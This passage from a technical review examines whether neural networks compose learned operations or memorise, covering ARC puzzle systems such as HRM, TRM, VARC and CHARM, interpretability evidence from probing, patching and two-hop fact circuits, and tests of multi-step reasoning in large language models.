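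The outer loop mattered much more. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes in total doubled it. Augmentation also mattered, though 300 variants per puzzle did almost as well as 1,000.

In the most important test of reuse, HRM trained only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the training puzzles or ConceptARC. It still scored 31%, so about three-quarters of its performance did not depend on the other 560 puzzles.

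ARC Prize interprets this result in two ways. One is that HRM mainly memorises how to solve the particular puzzles it will be tested on. The other is that training uses gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, to write a program for each puzzle into the network.

The two readings overlap. The test grids are new, so HRM must have learned a mapping and not just stored the examples, and such a mapping is a program in a loose sense. The readings differ on how much practice on other puzzles should help. It should help little if HRM learns a separate mapping for each puzzle, but a lot if HRM assembles its programs from shared operations. In that case, a new puzzle should also require little further learning.

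The 31% score doesn't settle this, because the network trained on 400 puzzles together and could have reused operations among them. ARC Prize proposed training a separate network on each puzzle but did not have time. It guessed that this would score about 21%, the same as an earlier system called CompressARC. CompressARC starts from random weights for every puzzle. ARC Prize reports elsewhere that the system has only 76,000 weights.

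### Training on one puzzle at a time

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* supplies nearly the missing experiment, with two other networks. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplifies HRM to a single network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. VARC, the network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treats each grid as an image. The researchers trained both on each evaluation puzzle separately, starting either from random weights or from a network pretrained on the 400 training puzzles. These are the best scores over several amounts of training:

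| | Each puzzle alone | With pretraining on other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |

TRM's 19.6% is close to ARC Prize's guess for HRM. Nearly half of TRM's best score depended on what it learned from other puzzles.

VARC is the more troubling case for anyone who wants to use ARC as a test of composition. It solved more than a third of the puzzles after training only on variants of each puzzle's own examples, so it cannot have reused operations learned from other puzzles. Its designers had built in some assumptions, such as the two-dimensional layout of the grid, and those plus a few examples were evidently enough. A network can therefore get a moderate ARC score without reusing anything it learned from other tasks.

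The researchers increased the amount of training, from about 15,000 to 300,000 presentations for a puzzle with three examples. Without pretraining, this improved both networks by about 8 points with 51 variants per puzzle, and by 18 to 19 points with 1,001. The longer test-time training used more than ten times as much compute.

ViTARC scored 0% after one pass through 10,000 fresh examples of a puzzle. VARC was trained on far fewer original examples but with 30 times as many presentations. The comparison is loose because the networks, puzzles and scoring rules differ, but it supports the suspicion that ViTARC's smaller runs failed because they were too short.

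### Taking away the task identifier

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a trained TRM that solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles. It solved none when they replaced every puzzle's identifier with the same blank one, and none when they gave each puzzle a random wrong identifier. They suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a program for the puzzle, and that the rest of the network runs the program, but they did not look inside the network to confirm this.

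The two zeros give little evidence about whether TRM stores a separate mapping for each puzzle or combines shared operations. Any network of this design should score close to zero without the right identifier, because the other examples are not in its input and the identifier is its only source of information about the rule. A person who received one grid and no examples would fail too. The test mainly rules out that TRM recognises a puzzle from the appearance of its test grid.

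Roye-Azar and colleagues also write that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training ones. If they mean that the network never trained on the evaluation identifiers, that cannot be right, because the network should do no better with an untrained identifier than with a random one. According to other descriptions of these systems, the training data does include the evaluation puzzles' examples.

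A second experiment is more informative about how TRM computes its answers. TRM repeats its computation in cycles, and this version was trained with four. After the first cycle, 38.25% of its answers were already correct, compared with 40.5% after the fourth. If TRM solved a puzzle by applying one operation per cycle, the later cycles should have improved accuracy more. However, each cycle passes through the network's layers many times, so TRM could apply several operations in a single cycle.

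HRM shows a similar pattern. When ARC Prize limited it to one pass at test time, the version trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than the version trained with one. The loop seems to help these networks learn a good mapping more than it helps them reason through a puzzle at test time.

### CHARM and the size of the task memory

Reports on these systems usually emphasise how small they are but leave out the vectors for the identifiers. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) counted these vectors in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*. ARC-AGI-1 has about 876,000 combinations of puzzle and variant, each with its own vector of 512 numbers, for a total of 448 million learned numbers. This task memory can be more than 30 times the size of the backbone, the part of the network that all puzzles share. For TRM the ratio is about 66.

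The table gives scores on the public evaluation puzzles. URM is a later relative of TRM, and CHARM is Zhao and colleagues' own system.

| System | Backbone | Backbone and task memory | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 475 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| URM | 14 million | 462 million | 61.8% | 18.2% |
| VARC | 73 million | 73 million | 60.5% | 11.1% |
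| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

VARC and CHARM also trained on generated examples, so comparing the scores does not isolate the effect of design. With TRM's training data, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3%, which suggests changes to the backbone bring smaller gains.

With a memory this large, the networks may store something about each individual variant, and one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments supports this. They replaced the full table with three smaller ones, for puzzle, orientation and colour arrangement, and added the three vectors together. In short training runs, this network solved 52.3% of puzzles when it could use any of the 362,880 colour arrangements. Limiting it to 1,000 arrangements reduced its score to 45.5%, but the same limit did not reduce the score of a network with the full table.

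This is probably because, with so many arrangements, almost every variant has its own colour vector, which can hold information about that variant. With only 1,000 arrangements, many puzzles share each vector.

CHARM keeps a little of this individual memory but builds most of the identifier from parts. If p is the vector for the puzzle, the main part of the identifier is

e = (1 + γ) ⊙ p + β,

where γ and β are vectors calculated from the orientation and colours, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. To this CHARM adds a correction based on 32 stored numbers for each variant. The new memory is a fifteenth of the size of the full table, and accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 was about two points higher, at 80.7%. What CHARM composes here is a puzzle with a recolouring or rotation. The formula does not involve the steps of a puzzle's solution.

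### What carries over to a new puzzle

The largest gains came from generated examples. For ARC-AGI-1, Zhao and colleagues used RE-ARC. For ARC-AGI-2, a coding agent wrote similar programs for all 1,000 training puzzles, and the researchers checked the results. Adding these examples raised CHARM's accuracy from about 65% to 81% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 19% to 37% on ARC-AGI-2. (The higher scores in the table come from longer training.)

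The programs generated examples only for training puzzles, so the improvement on evaluation puzzles must have come from training on other puzzles. ARC Prize's conclusion that little transfers between puzzles therefore holds for HRM and its data, but not for small networks in general. Training on other puzzles apparently helps a network more when it has enough examples to learn their rules properly.

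Zhao and colleagues also tested how much a network has to learn for each new puzzle. They trained CHARM on ARC-AGI-1, then froze the backbone and let the network learn only a vector of 512 numbers from each new puzzle's examples. It solved 39.7% of 233 unfamiliar puzzles from ARC-AGI-2's training set and 10.8% of 114 from its public evaluation set. With 32 numbers per puzzle, it solved 20.3% of the first group. A network with the full table scored 19.7% and 4.5%, although it updated about a thousand times as many numbers.

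This is the best evidence for interpreting the vector as a program. A frozen backbone cannot store anything about a new puzzle, so the short vector has to use operations the network already has. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* describes a similar result for a version of VARC, which solved a significant share of new puzzles by adjusting only a task-specific vector.

But a network can draw on existing operations without combining them. A vector could also select a whole mapping that the network learned for an earlier puzzle with nearly the same rule. That would fit the lower score on the evaluation set, whose puzzles are less likely to resemble familiar ones, though they are also harder in other ways. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to know which operations each puzzle requires and hold out particular combinations.

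Zhao and colleagues came close to this in an experiment outside ARC. They used 1,500 rules for updating a 16 × 16 grid of cells, in the style of the Game of Life, where each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The network had to predict the grid after one, two, four or eight updates. They trained it on each rule with only one of these numbers, then tested it on the 4,500 remaining combinations of rule and number.

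CHARM's design got 58.9% of new grids right for combinations seen in training. For unseen combinations, a network with a separate identifier for each combination got 0%, which was inevitable because those identifiers had never been trained. A network that built the identifier from the rule and the number of updates got only 3.7%. Some of that may reflect composition equivalence, because a grid that stops changing after two updates looks the same after eight.

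The network had the correct labels for the rule and the number of updates, and had practised each of them, but it could seldom apply a familiar rule a different number of times. Prediction errors build up over several updates, and practising each rule with only one number of updates gives a network little reason to separate the two. Still, the result matches those of Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, whose networks learned sequences of grid transformations well but failed on the sequence left out of training.

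### Frontier models and ARC-AGI-3

The largest language models have now almost solved the first two versions of ARC. They receive a puzzle's examples in the input and answer without changing their weights. Training on each test puzzle is therefore not the only way to solve ARC.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, removes the examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so there are no input-output pairs to augment.

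The table combines results that ARC Prize published in October and November 2026 with figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
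| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% on the games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play.

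Such notes are more direct evidence of reusable parts than a score is, because the model can apply a written rule to a new situation. The same model gains 16 to 48 points when it can keep its earlier reasoning, so a low score in the standard set-up does not show that the model cannot work out the rules.

Outsiders cannot tell from these results how the models acquired their abilities, because they do not know what was in the training data. The small networks are much weaker, but researchers control all of their training data. Faisal reports that the winning system in the 2026 ARC Prize competition scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

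*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which several copies of a language model independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle and a further step revised their answers. This system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Its programs are separate from the network's weights, so a researcher can read which operations they combine, but nobody can read this from the vector that HRM or CHARM learns for a puzzle.

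## What networks compute internally

When researchers cannot tell from a network's scores how it produces its answers, they can examine the vectors it computes along the way. They usually want to find out whether the network computes an intermediate result and uses it, or goes directly from input to output.

### Fifty thousand runs of one experiment

Nearly all of the 50,000 recurrent networks mentioned earlier fitted their training data, but only about 2% scored above 80% on the compositional test. That experiment, from *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018), used eight random tables as primitives. Each table maps three-bit strings, such as 010, one-to-one to three-bit strings. The researchers trained the networks first on the single tables, then on the single tables together with all 64 compositions of two tables. For each composition, they left two of the eight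 possible inputs out of training.

On these missing inputs the networks averaged 19.6%, and only 0.75% of them scored above 90%. A learner that stored a separate table for each composition could fill in its missing entries only by elimination. With two outputs left for two inputs, it would be right about half the time. The best networks must therefore have used what the compositions have in common.

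Liška and colleagues then took the starting weights of one of the best networks and trained from them 1,000 more times, and did the same with one of the worst. The two sets of scores looked alike, so the starting weights had not determined the outcome. They attribute the outcome to minor random factors such as the order of the training examples. Networks with the same design, tasks and training scores can thus contain different solutions.

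Even the successful networks composed only in a weak sense. Networks did not generalise well to compositions that were missing from training. Training without the single tables also raised the share of networks above 90% accuracy from 0.75% to 5.55%. Liška and colleagues conclude that the successful networks treated a name like "gc" as one label, without splitting it into g and c, and learned their own versions of the tables from the compositions.

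### Reading, swapping and removing

Researchers often look for an intermediate result by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the result from the network's internal vectors. The logit lens, which needs no training, passes a vector from a middle layer through the network's own output step to find the word that the vector most resembles. Both methods can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

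To test whether a network uses the information in its internal activity, researchers change that activity and observe the effect on its answers. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy a vector from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. In ablation, they replace part of the network's activity with zeros or an average and see which answers become wrong. A circuit is a set of parts of the network that carries out a task.

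Probes can mislead even about what a network has learned. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to halve a number n if it is even and compute 3n + 1 if it is odd. The networks received numbers in base 8, one digit at a time. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input.

| What the probe received | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of the answer |
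|---|---|---|
| The input digits themselves | 100% | 61% |
| Vectors from an untrained encoder | 100% | 85% |
| Vectors after 2,000 training steps | 100% | 94% |
| Vectors after 160,000 training steps | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so any encoder that preserves the digits will pass that test. The first digit of the answer can depend on several input digits, and here training did help, but the trained encoder's 94% means much less given that an untrained one gives 85%. A probe result therefore needs two baselines, one from the raw input and one from an untrained network.

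A second experiment measured how useful the encoder's vectors were. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder, the part that writes the answer, on top of it. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96% on a trained encoder and 27% on an untrained one. With 50,000 numbers, it exceeded 98% on both, so the large training set again hid the difference between an encoder that had learned useful vectors and one that had not.

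Language models can also contain information that does not show in their answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested inferences such as whether "the runner set a new record" implies "the runner set a record". Probes did better than a random baseline in every model. Yet one version of Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 on this test before it was trained to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that their probes do not show whether the models use the information.

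### Delayed generalisation on two-hop facts

A question that combines two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born, takes two "hops". The intermediate answer, Michelle, is the bridge between them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on data similar to that of Kohli and colleagues. They used 40,000 artificial facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop training question.

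After about 14,000 updates, a network answered its training questions almost perfectly but got at most 9.2% of new questions about the same facts right. Its accuracy on those new questions then rose towards 100% after about 50 times as many updates, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking". The network still scored zero after 2 million updates on questions that combined the reserved 5% of facts with one another.

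Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much each solution has to store. This network was trained on about 274,000 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for each fact that could be used in them. To memorise everything, it must store the answers to these questions and the 40,000 facts, about 314,000 items in total. A network that composes needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising comes first because it is quicker to learn, but training penalises large weights and so favours the more compact solution in the long run. A stronger penalty did shorten the delay.

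On this account, the number of questions per fact should matter more than the total amount of data, and it did. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the number of questions per fact fixed did not shorten the delay.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that more data alone removed the delay in base 8, at a threshold somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 different numbers. The two results are compatible because extra numbers are further examples of one rule, whereas extra entities add new facts to store and so do not make composing more efficient relative to memorising.

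Patching and the logit lens showed how the trained network answers. Its lower layers look up the first fact and produce a vector for the bridge. Its upper layers combine this vector with the second relation, such as "born in", and look up the second fact. At the start of the delay, the logit lens could already identify the bridge in the middle layer, but replacing that vector hardly affected the answer. Replacing it had a larger effect as the network learned to generalise. The logit lens alone would therefore have suggested that the network was composing facts long before it did so.

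The circuit also explains the failure on reserved facts. The network can use a fact as the second hop only if its upper layers store a copy, and training does not reward storing a copy there if the fact never appears as a second hop.

Comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, avoid this problem. The network can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After a similar delay, it did generalise to comparisons between reserved facts. This matches Ramesh and colleagues' direct models, which could combine a shuffle with a letter map but not two letter maps.

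### Where the two-hop circuit stops working

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two hops separately. Their network learned to answer questions with a reserved fact in the first hop, as long as the other fact had appeared in the second hop in training. It never learned to answer questions with a reserved fact in the second hop. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same failure for ordinary facts that the researchers had kept out of the second hop. The network has learned these facts, so the problem is module coverage.

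Zhang and colleagues also found why training on single facts does not help. The network already has the answer to a single-fact question by the middle layer, and the upper layers only convert it into output, so they are never trained to look facts up. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the reserved facts in the form of vectors, without any two-hop questions, accuracy rose substantially. Running the same four layers twice solved all four kinds of question, in line with Kohli and colleagues' results. Both fixes follow from this explanation, so their success is good evidence for it.

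However, repeating layers does not make the circuit fully general. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks of this type that had learned to combine reserved facts. The networks could immediately use a new fact in the first hop, but when the new fact was in the second hop, they often found the bridge and still gave the wrong answer.

In another version, He and colleagues added training questions that used the reserved facts only in the second hop. Accuracy on test questions rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the bridge in the middle layers. These networks scored about as well as the others on the original facts, but the internal difference mattered for new facts, which these networks failed to combine with old ones.

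Patching and ablation can show that one network uses a mechanism on the examples researchers tried, but not that the mechanism covers every case. In these networks, it worked for some facts and not for others.

### Induction heads

Networks can also compose operations on the text they are reading. If a text contains A B C and later A B, a network that has learned to copy will predict C. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers on sequences in which a stretch of 10 to 19 symbols occurred twice (*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*).

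The two-layer network solved this with two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other positions. The first head records at each symbol which symbol came before it, so C is marked with "B". When the network reaches the second B, the second head finds the C marked with "B" and copies it. Researchers call the second head an induction head. A one-layer network did not learn the rule.

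The two-layer network learned to copy quite suddenly, after about 2,000 updates, just as the output of the first head came to match what the second head responds to. It could then copy stretches of 25 symbols, longer than any in training. Networks again needed varied training data to learn the rule. When the repeated stretches came from a pool of fewer than 740 patterns, networks did not learn it within 20,000 updates, though they could memorise a small pool.

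Song and colleagues then removed 50 induction heads from each of several language models. In one task, the models saw examples and then sorted words into categories such as "animal" and "plant". Removing the heads hardly changed accuracy when the categories had their ordinary names. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names, accuracy fell far more than it did when 50 random heads were removed. The researchers suggest that the models rely on memorised facts for familiar prompts and also need induction heads for unfamiliar ones.

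This explanation is incomplete. Another task asks the models to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". No memorised fact about these names supplies the answer, yet the models still did well with common names without their induction heads, so they must have had another way to work it out. The models did need induction heads to solve ordinary school maths problems step by step. Removing 250 of them cut Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 59% to 1%, while removing 250 random heads cut it to 50%.

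### Arithmetic: an algorithm or a collection of rules?

Arithmetic is a good way to distinguish memorising from computing, because no network can store the answer to every sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models neither memorise nor compute answers in the usual sense. The study covered four models, including Llama 3 8B, on calculations with numbers up to about 1,000, such as 226 − 68.

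Nikankin and colleagues located a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance by their measure, then examined its individual neurons, the units whose activity a layer adds up to produce its output. Many neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Others respond to remainders or to patterns of digits. Together, such rules can identify an answer that no single rule could. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

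Ablation supported the account. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%, on calculations to which the rule applied, and had a smaller effect on other calculations. However, the researchers chose the categories of rule, and they note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B uses a more orderly mechanism across several tasks. To work out which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It adds in the same way for weekdays, hours and plain sums, using 28 neurons in one layer.

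The evidence comes mainly from patching between tasks. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the vector for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from months to sums produced the expected total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Even where the model had named the wrong month, patching recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, which means that in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

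This is strong evidence that a pretrained model reuses a primitive and feeds its output into a second operation. It also illustrates the limits of probing. The model's vectors for months form a circle, but at the place where the model adds, the circle appeared only several layers after the addition. Finding the circle therefore doesn't establish that the model adds by counting around it.

The two accounts of arithmetic differ less than they seem to. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons fall into groups that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. A position in a cycle is much like a remainder, so a set of partial rules can combine into a reusable method of addition. Other researchers have found separate pathways for individual digits, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the overall question as still open.

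Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as a sum, a word problem or a line of Python code. In three Llama models, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

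Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because some of the copied activity comes from layers where a probe can already decode the answer. The copying may therefore have transferred the finished answer, regardless of how the model computed it. The shared neurons also did not always play the same role, since on average only 31% of them fell into exactly the same rule categories in all three formats.

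### Two routes in the same model

One model can also solve different tasks in different ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave Llama 3 3B tasks that apply one function and then another, and used the logit lens on those it solved. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear.

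In 82% of individual examples, the signal for the intermediate result was either clear or almost absent. The signal could also differ between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling. In the second task, its strength varied widely from one number to the next.

The model's route accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The model used the direct route more often in tasks where adding one fixed vector to its representation of the input gives roughly its representation of the answer, and this property accounted for 65% of the variation in route. A model can apparently learn a shortcut for a whole composition when its representations allow one.

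A missing signal is weaker evidence than a clear one, because the logit lens detects only information in a form close to the model's output vocabulary. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second method of reading the vectors, and their interventions also supported the distinction between the two routes.

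## Tests of large language models with unknown training data

Khandelwal and Pavlick could look inside Llama 3 because Meta publishes the model's weights. Meta does not publish the training text, nor do most other developers of large language models. Outsiders therefore cannot keep a combination out of the training data, or even check whether it was there. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, this means a high score could reflect either composition or memorisation.

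Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. Researchers can reduce it by writing new questions or keeping their questions private, but a new question may still require a combination of steps that appears in the training data. A maths problem written yesterday may need the same steps, in the same order, as hundreds of published ones. Researchers have tried several ways to address this problem.

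### Knowing two facts without combining them

The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" combines two facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions of this kind and on the separate facts behind them. Their measure, the compositionality gap, leaves out every question for which the model lacks one of the facts:

gap = (both facts right, combined answer wrong) / (both facts right).

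*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, could supply both facts needed for each of 20 combined questions but answered only 12 of them correctly, a gap of 40%. With different wording, it answered 14 correctly, a gap of 30%. Models often stopped halfway, for instance by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

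Larger models have smaller gaps, up to a point. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured an average gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. The model with 70 billion weights did as well as the largest. These models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. OpenAI's o4-mini, which does reason in writing first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not.

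*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on recent open models, with written reasoning switched off. It used facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64% of the two-fact questions, and at most 12% of those with four or more facts.

The same models answered every two-fact question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. The prompts used invented names for all people and things and included 16 other chains, so the models had to follow the right one. Their difficulty combining remembered facts therefore does not come from a general inability to do one lookup after another. It looks more like the problem in the small two-hop networks, whose upper layers could use a fact as the second hop only if they held their own copy of it.

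This ability did not extend reliably to another test that also put all the necessary information in the prompt. The prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the models had to name a point exactly two links away from a given one. They succeeded 9 to 40% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing in a network with an average of three links per point. Each step in the fact chains has only one possible continuation, whereas a point in the network has several neighbours, and the model must also rule out points directly linked to the starting point.

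### Answers that the model may have seen whole

A small gap is ambiguous, because the combined answer may be in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that often saw "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" in training could give the right answer without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore drop questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

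Testing models on invented facts is a stricter safeguard. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. No training document can have contained the combined answer, so this success is good evidence of composition. The failure with two invented facts is harder to generalise from, because models may store facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts learned throughout pretraining.

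Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, combined real facts in ways that hardly anyone would write down. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's score is slightly uncertain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may occasionally have reasoned without showing it.

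Greenblatt also compared two ways of combining the same kinds of fact. "What is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died?" needs two lookups that a model can make at the same time. "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube?" needs a further lookup that depends on the sum. These are the results on larger sets of such questions:

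| Model | Add two facts | Add two facts, then name the element |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Small networks trained from scratch showed the same contrast between parallel and dependent lookups. Claude Opus 4.5 can presumably name the element with atomic number 82, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain its low score in the last column.

### Longer calculations

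Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, kept the operations the same and made the problems larger. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum. They drew each solution as a graph with a point for every intermediate result. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34 after carrying the 6 from 63, and finally 343.

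GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Neither training it on the written steps nor continuing for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, changed this. As with the letter maps, a very large training set produced high accuracy only on problems like those in training.

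To explain the successes, Dziri and colleagues looked for parts of the answer that a model could get without the full calculation. If Y is a part of the answer and X a part of the question, they calculated

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The value is 1 when X settles Y completely. The last digits of two numbers settle the last digit of their product, for example, and the models did learn this pattern.

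They also took each intermediate result in a test problem and counted how often the whole calculation leading up to it had occurred in the fine-tuning data. Such matches were much more frequent in problems the model got right. Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen, without learning the general procedure. In one group of problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps, which also suggests that the model did not get those answers from the steps.

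The matching result is a correlation, and it could arise because some calculations are easy. Calculations with zeros and ones recur often in any set of multiplications, and models are also less likely to get them wrong. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not inspect the models' internal activity, and that a larger budget might have allowed more data and longer training.

Models have since become much better at multiplication. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit numbers, but every model failed at 15 digits.

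### How much of the decline is just accumulated error?

A model that can compose could still produce a falling curve like this. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products, which is 9 for three digits, 64 for eight and 225 for fifteen. A model that applied the right procedure, got each product right 99% of the time and made no other mistakes would be 91% accurate at three digits, 53% at eight and 10% at fifteen. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's 59% accuracy on three-digit problems in 2023 corresponds to about 94% per product.

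Dziri and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, and mistakes rarely cancel out, the chance of a correct result shrinks roughly as (1 − ε)ⁿ. They present this as a limit on transformers, but it applies equally to a person who works through the steps by hand and never checks the work.

*LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in subjects from chemistry to chess, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Frontier models can do each step on its own, but a full solution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning. When the benchmark came out, the best score was 9.8%, from GPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced. A model that got 99% of steps right would also score about 10% on problems that took 230 steps.

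Testing each part of a task on its own can distinguish accumulated error from a failure to combine the parts. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model completes each stage from a correct starting point, using those rates to predict how often it should complete the whole task, and comparing the prediction with its actual rate. Only an actual rate lower than predicted would be evidence that long tasks pose a difficulty beyond accumulated error.

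Few results allow this comparison. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports results on computer tasks made of six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs, while GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. The completion rates must be close to the segment rates raised to the sixth power, because the researchers measured both in the same runs. A modest difference per segment therefore becomes a threefold difference overall, but the figures do not measure how the models would do on each segment alone.

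Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, put two unrelated maths problems into one prompt. On average, eight reasoning models solved both problems in only 8.2% of single attempts. Requiring two correct answers explains part of this low score, since a model that solves each problem half the time would solve both a quarter of the time. The two answers also shared a limit of 10,240 tokens, which may have cut some of them short. Neither problem depends on the other's answer, so the test measures reliability more than composition.

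### Familiar tasks with something changed

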